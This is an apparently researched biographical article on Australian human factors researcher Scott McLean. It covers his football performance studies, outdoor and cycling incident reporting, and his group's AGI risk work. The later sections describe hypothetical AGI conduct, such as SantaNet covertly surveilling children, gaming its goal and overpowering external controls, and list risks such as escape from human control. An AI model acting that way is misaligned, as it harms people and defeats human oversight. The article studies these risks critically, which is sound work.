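# Scott McLean: from football research to the risks of artificial general intelligence

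## Training, doctoral research on football, and later posts

Scott McLean is an Australian researcher in human factors, the study of how people, tools and organisations work together. He trained in sport and exercise science at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, coached football, and in 2018 received a doctorate there on how analysts measure performance in football matches. Since about 2020 he has also co-written papers on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In those papers, AGI means a non-human agent with intelligence at or above the human level across many tasks.

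McLean's methods connect his football research to his work on AGI risk. In *Performance Analysis in Sport*, McLean and Paul Salmon, the professor who founded McLean's research centre, proposed that football analysts borrow several techniques from human factors. These included Cognitive Work Analysis, which maps what a system is for and what it needs to work, and the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a system as linked networks of tasks, agents and information. Neither technique is specific to football, and the Sunshine Coast group later applied related methods to imagined AGI systems.

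### The discipline and its vocabulary

Practitioners use the names "human factors" and "ergonomics" interchangeably, or combine them. *What is Ergonomics?*, a page by the Australian professional society HFESA, uses the international definition of the field as the study of interactions among humans and the other elements of a system, with the aim of improving both human well-being and the performance of the whole system. If nurses on one ward keep picking up the wrong drug, a practitioner would examine the labels and the length of the shifts before considering whether a nurse was careless. Salmon complained to Sunshine Coast News (2021) that people often mistake the field for the design of office desks and chairs, when it is "a systems science that is all about understanding complex systems".

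A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations and technology that depend on one another to do a job. Examples include a football club and a road network, where drivers and vehicles depend on signals, licensing and police to travel safely.

Systems thinking means explaining results by the interactions between the parts of a system instead of by one part or one person. McLean, Salmon and colleagues (2017) use road safety as their example in *What's in a game?*. An older style of research looked for the driver behaviour that causes crashes, such as speeding or drink driving. Systems researchers also model the conditions that lead drivers to behave that way, such as enforcement, training and road design. The opposite approach, reductionism, measures each part separately and treats the sum as the whole. Most of McLean's doctoral work criticises football analysis for taking this approach.

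### Degrees, coaching and the research centre

All three of McLean's degrees are from the University of the Sunshine Coast, according to his staff profile there, *Dr Scott McLean*. He took a bachelor's degree in sport and exercise science, then a Master of Science in 2015. His master's research was conventional exercise physiology. In *The effect of recovery duration on muscle oxygenation, heart rate, perceived exertion*, McLean (2015) studied how more rest between bouts affects players in small-sided games, the three-a-side matches that coaches use as fitness training.

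McLean, Kerhervé and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment of the same design in *The Effect of Recovery Duration on Vastus Lateralis Oxygenation, Heart Rate*. Twelve experienced men from one team in the second tier of Australian football played six bouts of two minutes, with 30 seconds of rest between bouts in one session and 120 seconds in the other. Sensors on the thigh tracked oxygen use in the muscle, and satellite trackers logged running. The longer rest let heart rates and muscles recover further, but the researchers found no significant difference during the bouts in distance, speed, heart rate or the overall effort players reported. They suggested that experienced players pace themselves. The sample was small, and usable heart-rate data came from only eight or nine of the twelve.

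Work like this measures one person's body at a time. McLean's doctorate moved away from that approach. The model of a match that McLean built next leaves out heart rate and energy expenditure, on the grounds that they do not indicate whether a team performed well.

McLean coached football during at least part of this period. In 2017 he was in charge of Kawana Football Club's team in the Premier League, a local Queensland competition unrelated to the English one.

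The doctorate brought him into the university's human factors centre. The centre dates from 2013, and the university formally recognised it in 2015, according to the University of the Sunshine Coast's page *Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science*. That is the centre's current name, but it was previously the Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems and still used the older name in its *2024 Research update*. Salmon created the centre and is listed as its director in the author notes to a 2017 paper by McLean, Salmon and colleagues. He is now deputy director, according to the university profile *Professor Paul Salmon RP*, and the centre is run by Gemma Read, another professor there who often co-writes papers with both men. The centre works on transport, defence, workplace safety, urban planning and sport, and Salmon leads its programme on AI safety.

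Sources differ on who supervised the doctorate. The thesis record lists only Colin Solomon, a physiologist who had also supervised McLean's master's. A May 2017 news item from the University of the Sunshine Coast, *Coach's research uncovers elite football factors*, names Salmon, Solomon and Adam Gorman, a specialist in motor learning. All three co-authored the main football papers from those years, so the news item's list is probably more complete.

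### Asking players and coaches what matters

McLean (2018), in *The Application of Human Factors Methods to Performance Analysis in Football*, started from several faults in existing match analysis. Its methods were limited and lacked a clear conceptual base, the results were of doubtful use to coaches, and researchers measured different things from practitioners. The natural first step was to list everything that makes up match performance, and then check which parts anyone measures.

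McLean and colleagues analysed football using Work Domain Analysis, the first phase of Cognitive Work Analysis. The method describes a system on five levels. The top level holds the system's purposes, and the second holds the criteria by which people judge progress, such as the score or the share of possession. The third holds general functions like attacking and defending. The fourth covers what the physical objects can do (a player can run, kick, head the ball and talk), and the fifth lists the objects themselves, including the pitch and the referee. Analysts read the links between levels as why, what and how. If the "what" is attacking, the link upwards shows why, to score goals, and the links downwards show how, such as by passing and moving.

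Five researchers drafted a model of this kind for the 90 minutes of an elite match. They were two human factors practitioners, two sport scientists, and a football researcher who was also a coach and former player. They then invited twelve football experts to attend one of two workshops, and eight accepted. According to the university, the experts included former captains of the Socceroos, the Australian men's national team, along with English Premier League players and professional coaches. All eight were English, Scottish, Welsh or Australian men. Four had played a combined 1,190 professional matches. Six had coached at professional or semi-professional level for a combined 93 years, though one man accounted for 41 of those.

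In the workshops, the researchers explained the method and took the group through the draft model level by level. They asked whether each item belonged, whether the links were right, and whether a coach would understand the wording. Discussion continued until the group agreed. The researchers revised the model during the discussion and went back to voice recordings afterwards. The paper describes no vote or rating that would show how strongly each man held a view, and the participants were all responding to a draft the researchers had already written.

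The experts settled on four purposes for a team in a match: to get the desired result, to carry out the game plan, to play in line with the club's ethos, and to improve as a team. These can conflict. A club known for attacking football may be most likely to get the result it wants by defending. The experts also said that the weight of each purpose depends on the importance of the match, which makes it hard to measure performance with any single index.

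Comparing the finished model with the research literature gave what McLean described to the university as six new measures.

| Measure | What the experts wanted to know | What already existed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of the pitch | Where passes, tackles and regains happen | Zone maps, which many studies left out |
| Penetration of defensive lines | How many defenders a pass takes out of play, and how often a team blocks such passes | No measure in the literature |
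| Gaining possession | Forced turnovers, loose balls won, time taken to win the ball back | Counts of tackles and interceptions; one study of time to regain the ball |
| Tempo | Whether a team plays at the right speed for the moment | Competing definitions, by touches per possession, ball speed or passes per minute |
| Communication | Who communicates with whom, in words and gestures | No known tool for football |
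| Adaptability | Whether a change of tactics or formation solves the problem it was meant to solve | Work on individual athletes, little on teams |

"New" fits some rows better than others. Researchers had already divided the pitch into zones and tried to define tempo, and the complaint was that these measures were used patchily or inconsistently. The stronger cases are those where an ordinary statistic misleads. For example, a player wins a header from a long ball, but the ball runs loose to an opponent. In a count of duels, the first player's team gets the credit, but the other team has the ball and may have placed a player there for that purpose.

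So the workshops are decent evidence of a gap between what researchers counted and what a group of very experienced football men cared about. They do not show that any of the six measures predicts results. The experts said, for instance, that players' talk stays on the task when a team is winning and turns emotional when it is losing. That may well be true, but they were relying on memory, and even if they are right, losing could cause the emotional talk rather than result from it. McLean and colleagues acknowledged the small number of participants and called for further validation, including with experts of other cultural backgrounds. In 2017 the university reported that a partnership with a club in the A-League, Australia's top professional competition, was using the measures, and McLean said the work had "already improved me as a coach", but neither the club's use nor his remark is a test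 of the measures.

The paper also claims that the analysis confirmed football to be a complex sociotechnical system. This is harder to accept, because Work Domain Analysis represents whatever it is applied to as a web of linked purposes and functions, so finding one in football is not a discovery. Salmon and McLean (2020) made the case more directly in *Complexity in the beautiful game*, arguing that a match, a club and a league each have the known characteristics of complex systems. That paper is a commentary, and they called for modelling studies to follow.

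### Passing networks behind goals

The other main strand of McLean's doctoral research used match data. Social network analysis treats players as nodes and passes as links, so it can describe the shape of a team's passing as well as the number of passes. A pass from the goalkeeper to a defender is a different link from the return pass. Each of the 11 players can pass to 10 others, so a team has 11 × 10 = 110 possible links. Network density is the share of possible links that carry at least one pass, so a team that uses 55 of the 110 has a density of 0.5. Centrality measures how well connected a player is to the rest of the network. Its simplest form, degree centrality, counts the links into and out of that player's node.

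*A social network analysis of the goal scoring passing networks* (McLean, Salmon and colleagues, 2018) examined the passes that led to goals at the 2016 European Championships. UEFA's *EURO 2016 technical report 4* (2016) recorded 69 goals in the group stage and 39 in the knockout rounds. In a new step, the researchers also calculated degree centrality for zones of the pitch to see which areas the scoring moves depended on, and found significant differences between zones.

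The networks had low density and short durations. Of these networks, 85% included passes within a zone or forward through the zones towards goal. The measures did not differ between the group stage and the knockout rounds, or between successful and unsuccessful teams. They did differ with the score at the time of the goal, which supports the workshop experts' view that numbers without match context are of little use to a coach.

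Much of the low density in these passing networks comes from how short scoring moves are. The Conversation's *Speed networking* (2016) reports an analysis of the 171 goals of the 2014 World Cup, in which the average scoring move involved around four players and lasted just under nine seconds. If the ball goes down a line of four players in three passes, the move uses 3 of the team's 110 possible links, a density of about 0.03. If only those four players are counted, it uses 3 of 12, or 0.25. Either way, a brief move cannot produce a dense network, however well the team passes during the rest of the match.

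The World Cup study found that the scoring moves of the four semi-finalists were almost three seconds shorter than those of teams that went out in the first round, and it recommended quick, direct attacks for Euro 2016. The Euro 2016 data showed no such gap between good teams and poor ones. One reading is that goals look much alike whoever scores them, and that better teams differ in how many of these moves they create or prevent, but goal data alone cannot settle this.

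The same limit applies to the tactical advice. The World Cup paper states that the longer a passing network continues, the less likely it is to end in a goal, but its sample includes only moves that ended in goals. If 900 short attacking moves produced eight goals and 100 long ones produced two, most goals would come from short moves, yet a short move would score 0.9% of the time and a long one 2%. Without data on the 990 moves that failed, an analyst can't tell whether short moves are more likely to score or just more common.

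In a 2017 paper, McLean, Salmon and colleagues compared goals by successful teams in the knockout stages of Euro 2016 and the 2016 Copa América, the South American championship. They found no differences in network measures, duration or pitch location, although the two continents are reputed to play in different styles. Each tournament supplied few goals, so this is only weak evidence that the styles become similar in front of goal.

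Match data of this kind can describe how every goal in a tournament came about without relying on anyone's memory, but it is little help in identifying causes. It also leaves out most of what the workshop experts had asked for, since a record of passes contains no talk or gestures. McLean addressed that gap in a further paper on combining communication and passing networks, which *Science and Medicine in Football* accepted in May 2018.

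### The award and later posts

In 2019 the Australian society gave McLean its David Ferguson Award. University biographies describe this as the prize for the best PhD thesis, but according to HFESA's *David Ferguson Award*, it goes to the best postgraduate or undergraduate honours thesis of the previous 24 months, judged on a summary paper and a supporting statement from the supervisor. The society lists two recipients that year, McLean and Andrea Ireland.

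McLean stayed at the centre as a research fellow in high performance sport and became theme leader for sport and outdoor recreation. He was later promoted to senior research fellow, the title he still held when The Sport Psych Show (2024) interviewed him that November. A University of the Sunshine Coast profile from his time in that post lists current projects including a reporting tool for cycling incidents, a study of accidents in outdoor recreation, and an Australian Research Council-funded project on managing the risks of AGI.

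By 2026 he had moved into consultancy as director of Leverage Point Consulting and was still affiliated with the university as an adjunct associate professor. His biography at Leaders in Sport describes him first as a specialist in systems thinking in sport and lists AI safety among his other fields, along with defence and road safety.

McLean has continued to research football. In December 2025, he, Isaiah Elstak and Salmon published a study of how 11 high-level coaches make decisions during matches. When a player was sent off, the coaches relied on mental models they already had. When their team was behind, they tended to assess the match before choosing what to do.

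## Incident reports and system models in outdoor recreation, road safety and sport

After the doctorate, McLean mostly studied injuries on school camps, bicycle crashes, struggling football clubs and doping. These studies apply systems thinking by tracing accidents and poor results to decisions at many levels, from governments and regulators to managers and the people directly involved.

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen set out this account in 1997. Goode, Read and colleagues (2016) explain in *Designing System Reforms* that Rasmussen thought safety depends on decisions at the top shaping daily practice and on information about daily practice getting back to the top. He also predicted that working habits drift as people save money and effort, which eventually weakens the protections. In AcciMap, his mapping method, analysts place each contributing factor at its level of the system and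 draw arrows from causes to effects.

### Mapping one accident

On 15 April 2008 a flash flood caught ten college students, their teacher and an instructor in the Mangatepopo Gorge in New Zealand. Six students and the teacher drowned. Salmon and Miranda Cornelissen, then at Monash University, used an independent inquiry's report to map the accident. Their article is available as Outdoors Queensland's *Understanding Accidents in the Great Outdoors*. McLean's outdoor studies use the same method, though he did not co-write this article.

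| Level | Factors at Mangatepopo |
|---|---|
| Government | No legislation covered led outdoor activities |
| Regulators | No body licensed activity centres |
| Company management | Financial pressure, rushed staff training, one instructor per activity in busy periods |
| Operational management | The field manager did not check the correct forecast on the back of a fax, or cancel all gorge trips |
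| People on the spot | The instructor went ahead, had a flawed evacuation plan and did not convey the danger |
| Equipment and surroundings | Bad weather, an incomplete weather report, a radio that failed in the gorge |

The arrows between entries matter as much as the entries because they show how one factor contributed to another. Financial pressure contributed to rushed training, and as a result an instructor with little experience of gorge walks had to make decisions in a flood. Replacing that instructor would not have changed the financial pressure or the training.

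A map like this organises investigators' findings, but it can't prove that a licensing body would have stopped the trip. The result also depends on the method. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter applied AcciMap and two other methods to Mangatepopo and got significantly different outputs. They recommended AcciMap with a fixed list of factors for each industry.

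### Three years of injuries in UPLOADS

The Understanding and Preventing Led Outdoor Accidents Data System (UPLOADS) applies this approach to everyday incidents. Salmon, Natassia Goode and colleagues developed it for Australian providers of supervised activities such as school camps, canyoning and sea kayaking, who have used it since 2014. Providers record injuries, illnesses and near misses, note what staff believe contributed to them, and send the data to the researchers. McLean later led several of the main analyses.

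Goode and colleagues write that in the first year, two researchers listed the factors in each report and the links between them, settled disagreements by discussion, and assigned each factor a code from a scheme built on Rasmussen's levels. If a student got blisters from new boots because the school never passed on the packing list, the coders could record the student's preparation, the footwear and the school's communication, with links between them.

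In *A systems-based incident reporting system for understanding and preventing injury* (2019), McLean, Goode and colleagues analysed the first three years of reports, from June 2014 to May 2017. The full paper followed in *Injury Prevention* in 2020. Thirty-five organisations reported 1,367 injuries, or 1.9 per 1,000 participants, across 20 kinds of activity. The researchers identified 2,234 contributing factors and 361 relationships between them. The factors involved schools, parents and the managers of activity centres as well as participants, equipment and terrain. The researchers concluded that prevention should address the whole system instead of individual risk-taking and error.

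The totals average about 1.6 factors per injury and roughly one link for every four injuries. The Mangatepopo inquiry produced a chain of causes for one event, but most of these reports could have contained only part of such a chain. The combined map therefore shows which factors appear in the data, but there may be no single injury that followed a path from top to bottom.

A later report, UPLOADS's *2022/2023 Annual Report* (2024), which McLean co-wrote, shows more clearly how the factors divide between levels. It covers 3,039 incidents, about three-quarters of them minor. Of roughly 5,800 mentions of contributing factors, about 94% concern the people involved, the environment or the equipment. Nearly all the rest concern schools, parents and management, and only six concern governance, education policy or regulation. Participants' mental or physical condition was mentioned most often (704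 times), followed by their decisions (585) and their experience (495).

The data contain factors at every level, as the researchers emphasise, but they are spread very unevenly. Minor injuries may mostly have local causes, or a camp leader filling in a form may see the wet rock and the tired child but not the budget meeting that cut the staff. Incident counts can't separate these explanations, and the case for reform at the top rests partly on Rasmussen's theory and on inquiries into disasters.

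### Missing reports, coding and untested remedies

Many incidents never enter the analysis. In 2022/23 UPLOADS had 135 registered organisations, but only 27 submitted data, and 23 of those sent usable records. In the first year, providers reported 1,020 incidents and described contributing factors for 523 of them.

Incomplete reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. The overall rate rose from 7.1 to 10.7 incidents per 1,000 participation days in 2022/23, with a particularly high rate in curriculum-based activities. The researchers thought changes in reporting practice had probably caused the jump in those activities. Matthew Morrison, presenting five years of data in Outdoors NSW & ACT's *Outdoor Safety Data That Changes Practice* in May 2026, similarly warned that an apparent rise in serious incidents might reflect better identification and reporting. By then the dataset held 20,752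 incidents.

McLean, Coventon and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,657 injuries, 532 illnesses and 146 psychosocial incidents over 357,691 participation days in *Incident reporting in the outdoors*. The abstract gives the rate of psychosocial incidents as 0.04 per 1,000 participation days, but the rate calculated from these counts is about 0.4.

Coding the reports also requires judgement. Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested the scheme in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*. Eleven outdoor practitioners twice coded factors from four incident reports, choosing among 14 broad codes and 107 detailed ones. On the detailed codes, agreement between practitioners averaged 58.5% the first time and 64.1% the second. The researchers concluded that the scheme did not yet meet reliability and validity requirements. The research team itself coded the reports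 behind the national figures, so this result applies to those figures only indirectly, but it is a reason to trust the broad levels more than fine distinctions within them.

In *Evaluation of a systems ergonomics-based incident reporting system*, McLean, Coventon and colleagues (2021) combined evidence from providers, industry representatives and the incident data. Experts considered UPLOADS an effective tool for improving safety, but providers were not implementing it properly. McLean and colleagues proposed more training and education, which may be hard to deliver. For *Challenges of translating Rasmussen's Accimap*, Goode, Shaw and colleagues (2021) surveyed users after 12 months and found that few had done the training they were already supposed to do. Users were also short of resources and found the system difficult to use.

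Expert approval does not show that injuries fell. The 2016 study by Goode and colleagues brought together 30 people from the outdoor sector to turn the first year's data into prevention plans. All ten plans for injuries required action at three or more levels, but none included a way for decision-makers to learn what effect their decisions had. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison group and had not established whether the plans were practical. They said they intended to run controlled trials of the design process. In 2026 the group was still looking ahead to a trial, this time of STARS, a planned system that would join UPLOADS to a risk assessment tool.

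### Cycling and the road system

McLean's most clearly documented work on road safety is the Cyclist Reporting of Incidents Tool (CRIT), an app for reporting crashes and near misses, many of which never reach official records. Cyclists used it to record how much they rode, what happened and what they thought had contributed to the incident.

*Toward Safer cycling* (McLean, Coventon and colleagues, 2022) introduced the app with two months of data from 153 registered users, who reported 30 incidents in 263 hours of riding. Jolene Cox led a longer study with McLean and colleagues, *An incident reporting and learning system to understand cycling incident causation* (2024), which analysed 12 months of data from 347 cyclists. They reported 22 crashes and 113 near misses in 1,962 hours, or 11.2 crashes and 57.5 near misses per 1,000 hours.

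Those rates are uncertain. The cyclists logged fewer than six hours each on average, so many probably recorded only some of their rides or soon stopped. If they were more likely to open the app after a fright, the true rates are lower. Even without such a bias, 22 crashes are so few that the true crash rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 17 per 1,000 hours.

The cyclists most often blamed the behaviour of road users, including cyclists, and the state of roads and bike lanes. Some also mentioned wider factors such as infrastructure maintenance. In a university media release quoted by Sunshine Coast News, Cox said the cyclists had named close to 50 distinct factors in crashes and close to 100 in near misses. Crashes and near misses shared factors, which supports collecting reports of near misses as early warnings. But these are only the cyclists' accounts, and a driver in the same incident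 might have described it differently. Cox and colleagues recommended similar systems for all road users. The university announced that it would withdraw the app on 30 June 2024, according to UniSC's *The Cyclist Reporting of Incidents Tool (CRIT)*.

McLean's road modelling is much less well documented. His University of the Sunshine Coast profile credits him with "complex system modelling of the road safety system", but the selected publications listed there include no road model. Salmon and Read published a road safety case study using several models in 2019, but McLean was not an author. He was the last of four authors on a 2021 review of factors in bicycle crashes, led by Salmon.

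### A recurring problem in coaching

Incident reports start from events, even when the records are patchy. In his sport studies, McLean more often started from what experts believe about a system. *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2019) used systems archetypes, which are standard diagrams of recurring problems, made up of feedback loops. A reinforcing loop pushes a change further in the same direction, as when births enlarge a population and lead to more births. A balancing loop resists change, as when deaths limit a population's growth.

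One archetype, "fixes that fail", describes clubs that keep sacking their coach:

1. A team loses several matches, and fans, sponsors and the media put pressure on the board.
2. The board replaces the coach and results improve. This is the balancing loop, because the action reduces the problem that prompted it.
3. The club's underlying problems remain, and after a delay they drag results down again. This is the reinforcing loop.
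4. The pressure returns and the board sacks the new coach.

McLean and colleagues advised boards, sponsors and fans to stop believing that a quick change will solve the problem, and to put time and money into its causes. They called this a leverage point, a place where a small change has large effects across a system.

The evidence they cite supports the advice better than it supports the diagram. A study by van Ours and van Tuijl of 42 dismissals over 14 seasons in the top Dutch league found that results improved after a sacking, but teams that kept their coach through a bad run also recovered, and the sackings brought no overall benefit. Boards tend to act at the bottom of a slump, when results are likely to improve anyway. If a team that usually averages 1.4 points a match takes 0.4 over five games, its next five will probably be better whoever is in charge. In that case the sacking is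 not even the temporary fix shown in the diagram's balancing loop, because the recovery was already likely.

The paper applies three more archetypes. In "shifting the burden", youth coaches make decisions for their players, who then never learn to make their own. In "drifting goals", coaches abandon a passing style after poor results. In "success to the successful", children born early in the selection year are more mature, so clubs pick them and give them better coaching. Research on birth dates in several countries supports this last archetype. For drifting goals in youth football, the researchers say they had no empirical data and relied on a football expert's account.

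Two researchers and an international coach built the diagrams, and four other specialists reviewed them. The descriptions of these seven people match the paper's seven authors, so the team appears to have validated its own diagrams. The curves of performance over time are conceptual and do not plot any club's results. McLean and colleagues offered the diagrams as templates to prompt discussion, and the diagrams suit that purpose better than predicting a club's future.

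### Doping, the methods book and AI in football

The doping research, which the World Anti-Doping Agency has funded, also moves attention away from the individual athlete. McLean, Morrison, Naughton and Salmon published a complex systems analysis of supplement use and unintentional doping in 2024, according to the publication list in UniSC's *Sport and Outdoor Recreation*. An athlete can fail a drug test after taking a supplement that contains a banned substance not listed on the label. A multi-level account of such a case would include the manufacturer, the regulator and whoever recommended the product. Mitchell Naughton led a related review of factors that contribute to doping, and McLean led a paper calling for a "paradigm shift" in prevention. Analyses like these can suggest where to intervene, but showing that an intervention reduces doping requires data from before and after it.

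McLean, Naughton and colleagues collected the group's methods in a 2025 book, *Systems Thinking Methods in Sport*, with instructions and a case study for each. Kati Lehtonen, in *Refreshing research ideas*, called the book pioneering and considered the practical examples its greatest strength. She also noted that some methods may produce more description than deep insight, which McLean and colleagues acknowledge, and regretted the lack of a concluding chapter on where the field should go.

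McLean also co-wrote a systematic review of AI applications in the football codes, which include soccer, rugby and Australian rules. Isaiah Elstak, a student at the centre, was its first author. The review covers a different subject from the group's research on AGI.

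## How the group came to study artificial general intelligence, and its review of the literature

McLean joined research on AGI that Salmon had already started. The group could question coaches or collect accident reports when it studied football and outdoor recreation, but AGI had no users or accidents to study, so the group's first publications on it relied on argument and imagined examples. McLean's main early contribution was to lead a review of other researchers' work on AGI.

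The group contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or driving a car. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) sets human-level intelligence as the lower limit for AGI but gives no upper limit. The term therefore covers both a machine about as capable as a good engineer and one far more capable than every engineer alive. A safeguard that would stop a good engineer might be useless against the more capable machine.

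### From a public article to a funded project

In January 2019 Salmon wrote about AGI for The Conversation with two other human factors researchers, Peter Hancock and Tony Carden. McLean was not an author. They took their main point from *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who sees the danger as coming from a machine's intelligence rather than from malice. For example, an AGI told to prevent HIV might kill everyone who carries the virus, a method its designers never thought to forbid.

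Salmon, Hancock and Carden argued that existing controls on people would not be enough. Many of those controls work through consciousness, emotion and moral values, and an AGI could do harm without having any of these. They called for three kinds of control, which the group has repeated in later writing:

- controls on developers, to ensure that they create safe systems
- controls inside the AGI, such as morals, decision rules and "common sense"
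- controls in the surrounding system, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure

The surrounding system is closest to the group's earlier work, since Rasmussen's account of accidents also runs from governments down to equipment. The method they proposed also came from safety research. Analysts would model a system's controls and how an AGI would probably behave within them, and look for risks. They would then design new controls and rerun the model to see whether the risks had gone. Predicting how the AGI would behave is the hard part, because nobody had any records of one in 2019.

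The group also thinks this work has to be done before AGI arrives. McLean and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people may get only one chance to manage AGI properly, because it could redesign itself until the first controls no longer worked. This differs greatly from UPLOADS, which depends on learning from accidents after they happen. The argument is strongest if AGI improves itself very quickly. If progress is gradual, early failures would do less damage, and incident reporting would be useful for AGI as well.

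Salmon, Carden and Hancock presented a paper on the subject, *Humanising non-human systems* (2019), at the Australian human factors society's conference that November. On 19 December the Australian Research Council approved a grant for the work, to run from 16 December 2020 to 15 December 2023. The grant was meant to forecast the risks of AGI systems and identify the controls needed to minimise them, according to the council's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). The council listed its value as A$460,522 in March 2021, and a variation that July raised it to A$506,574.20. The increase is exactly 10%, the rate of Australia's goods and services tax, so it may be tax and not extra money for research.

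### Prometheus and SantaNet

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered what their discipline could offer the designers of an AGI. Their test case was Prometheus, a fictional AI from Tegmark's book. In an extract on *Nautilus* magazine's website, the team behind Prometheus sets it to earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where it can do about half the task categories acceptably well.

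Salmon and colleagues reviewed 15 categories of human factors methods and found that all of them could contribute to AGI design, although some would need extending. This is a weak test because practitioners were judging their own discipline's tools against a fictional machine. Finding every category useful also does not help a designer choose between them. The paper is more convincing as an argument for including human factors specialists in AGI projects.

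In *Paul Matthew Salmon*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, Salmon traces his concern with AI safety to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to leave human operators with the hardest jobs, such as taking over in an emergency, while giving them less practice. Salmon thinks AI could transform health and wellbeing worldwide but also sees many risks, some existential. He believes that human factors theory and methods are the key to managing these risks. The Prometheus paper supports only the weaker claim that they could help.

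In December 2020, McLean, Jason Thompson, Salmon, Read and Carden wrote *The ghost of Christmas yet to come* for The Conversation. They imagined SantaNet, an AGI with the goal of delivering presents to all the world's deserving children in one night. To find out who deserves a present, SantaNet might secretly watch children all year. To reduce its workload, it might raise the standard for good behaviour or give children incentives to misbehave. If naughty children still get coal, it might mine on a huge scale. It might even use all of Earth's resources to make toys, like the AGI in Bostrom's well-known example, which turns the planet into a paperclip factory.

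SantaNet makes the three kinds of control easier to picture. A law could require the developers to submit its plans for a safety check, its decision rules could forbid secret surveillance, and aviation authorities could close airspace to its drones. But McLean and his co-authors wondered how SantaNet would respond if someone denied its drones airspace, and they expected a superintelligent system to win any confrontation. If they are right, controls in the surrounding system would work only against weaker AGIs, and safety would depend much more on the developers and what they build into the machine. The article lists things that could go wrong without estimating how likely they are.

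### How the review found 16 papers

McLean and colleagues knew of many books, white papers and blogs about the dangers of AGI. They wanted to know how much formal research had followed, and which risks it covered. To find out, they did a systematic review, in which researchers publish their search terms and selection rules so that others can repeat the work. Their review appeared online in August 2021 and in print in 2023.

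On 26 August 2020 the group searched the academic databases of Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It combined five phrases, including "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI" and "technological singularity", with words such as "safety", "risk" and "threat". A paper qualified if it was in English, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and dealt with the risks of AI at or above human level.

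| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Search results (Scopus 61, Web of Science 58, ACM 17) | 136 |
| After removal of 39 duplicates | 97 |
| After a check of titles and abstracts | 17 |
| After full reading | 11 |
| After adding papers from bibliographies | 16 |

In the last stage, the researchers checked the bibliographies of the papers they had found, picked out 18 more candidates and kept five. They then recorded each paper's authors and date, its field, the kind of AGI it described, its method, the risks it identified and the controls it proposed.

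### What the papers contained

Half of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, two assessed existing standards or law, and one was a survey of university students in Taiwan about AI in 12 professions, self-driving vehicles and smart homes.

One of the modelling papers, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, used fault trees, in which an analyst starts with a catastrophe and works back to the events that would have to combine to cause it. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent at 10%, the chance that containment then fails at 50%, and the chance that its goals are unsafe in that case at 40%. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%. The tree shows which assumption matters and where a safeguard would help, but the three inputs are still judgements. McLean and colleagues found that Barrett and Baum's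 paper was the only one in the set to combine safeguards in society, restrictions on the AGI and the design of the AGI.

Another model, by Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, treated the race to build AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor bears the cost of competing but only the winner gets the prize. One of their proposals was to offer a second prize, so that less depends on coming first.

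The two assessments were critical of existing institutions. Peter Bradley found that ISO 31000, the global standard for risk management, left organisations open to unanticipated risks from AGI. Reinmar Nindler concluded that the United Nations needed stronger powers and suggested a treaty, international oversight and an enforcement agency.

McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories. The controls in the table are examples from the papers.

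| Risk category | What it covers | A proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from human control | Failures of confinement during development, and loss of control afterwards | An "oracle" that can answer questions but not act |
| Unsafe goals | Goals that people set badly, or that the AGI makes unsafe as it improves itself | Fallback goals |
| Development of unsafe AGI | Poor-quality systems that come out of a race to be first | A second prize for the runner-up |
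| Poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI with the wrong morals, or no capacity for moral reasoning | Machines designed as moral agents |
| Inadequate management | Weak risk management and law | An international treaty |
| Existential risks | Threats to humanity as a whole, including mass suffering | Designs that stay well away from any that could cause mass suffering |

These categories overlap. A company racing a rival, with no regulator to stop it, might release an AGI with badly chosen goals and no moral sense, which then escapes control and threatens humanity. This scenario fits all six categories. Five describe causes or conditions, while "existential risks" describes a result. The list is therefore useful for checking that a discussion has not left something out, but counting risks by category would not mean much.

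McLean and colleagues also identified gaps. Few of the papers used models, few looked at a particular field, and none dealt with healthcare or defence. Yet Baum's 2017 survey had found military connections in nine of 45 active AGI projects. Researchers used many names for roughly the same thing, including "superintelligent agent" and "high-level machine intelligence".

Only three of the 16 papers described what their AGI did, and this gap affected the group's later work more than any other. Most risk assessment methods need at least a description of the tasks and goals involved, and an AGI that runs a hospital can fail in different ways from one that flies a drone. The group later wrote such descriptions for its own studies of a road traffic AGI and an uncrewed combat aircraft.

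### What the search left out

The database search missed five of the 16 papers, which the group found only because other papers cited them. The inconsistent terminology probably contributed, since a search for five phrases can easily miss papers that use a different one. A wider search might have found more.

The selection rules were a bigger limitation. McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers, books and preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Much of the research on AI safety appears in these forms. They also excluded papers that dealt only with algorithms, engineering or programming, where a computer scientist might look first for ways to make an AGI safe. These exclusions partly explain their finding that peer-reviewed research was scarce, since many computing conferences also use peer review. They also applied the rules imperfectly, since the reference list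 gives one of the 16 papers they included, by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, as a chapter in an edited book.

McLean and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that computer scientists routinely publish new research in peer-reviewed conference proceedings, that their search might have missed eligible articles, and that work outside the journals had shaped their own thinking. They argued for journals mainly because of their influence on policy. Bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on peer-reviewed research, so policymakers may not take AGI risk seriously if most of the writing on it is in books and commentaries. As an example of the imbalance, they cited a 2015 survey of the field by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, in which fewer than a third of the 314 references were peer-reviewed journal articles.

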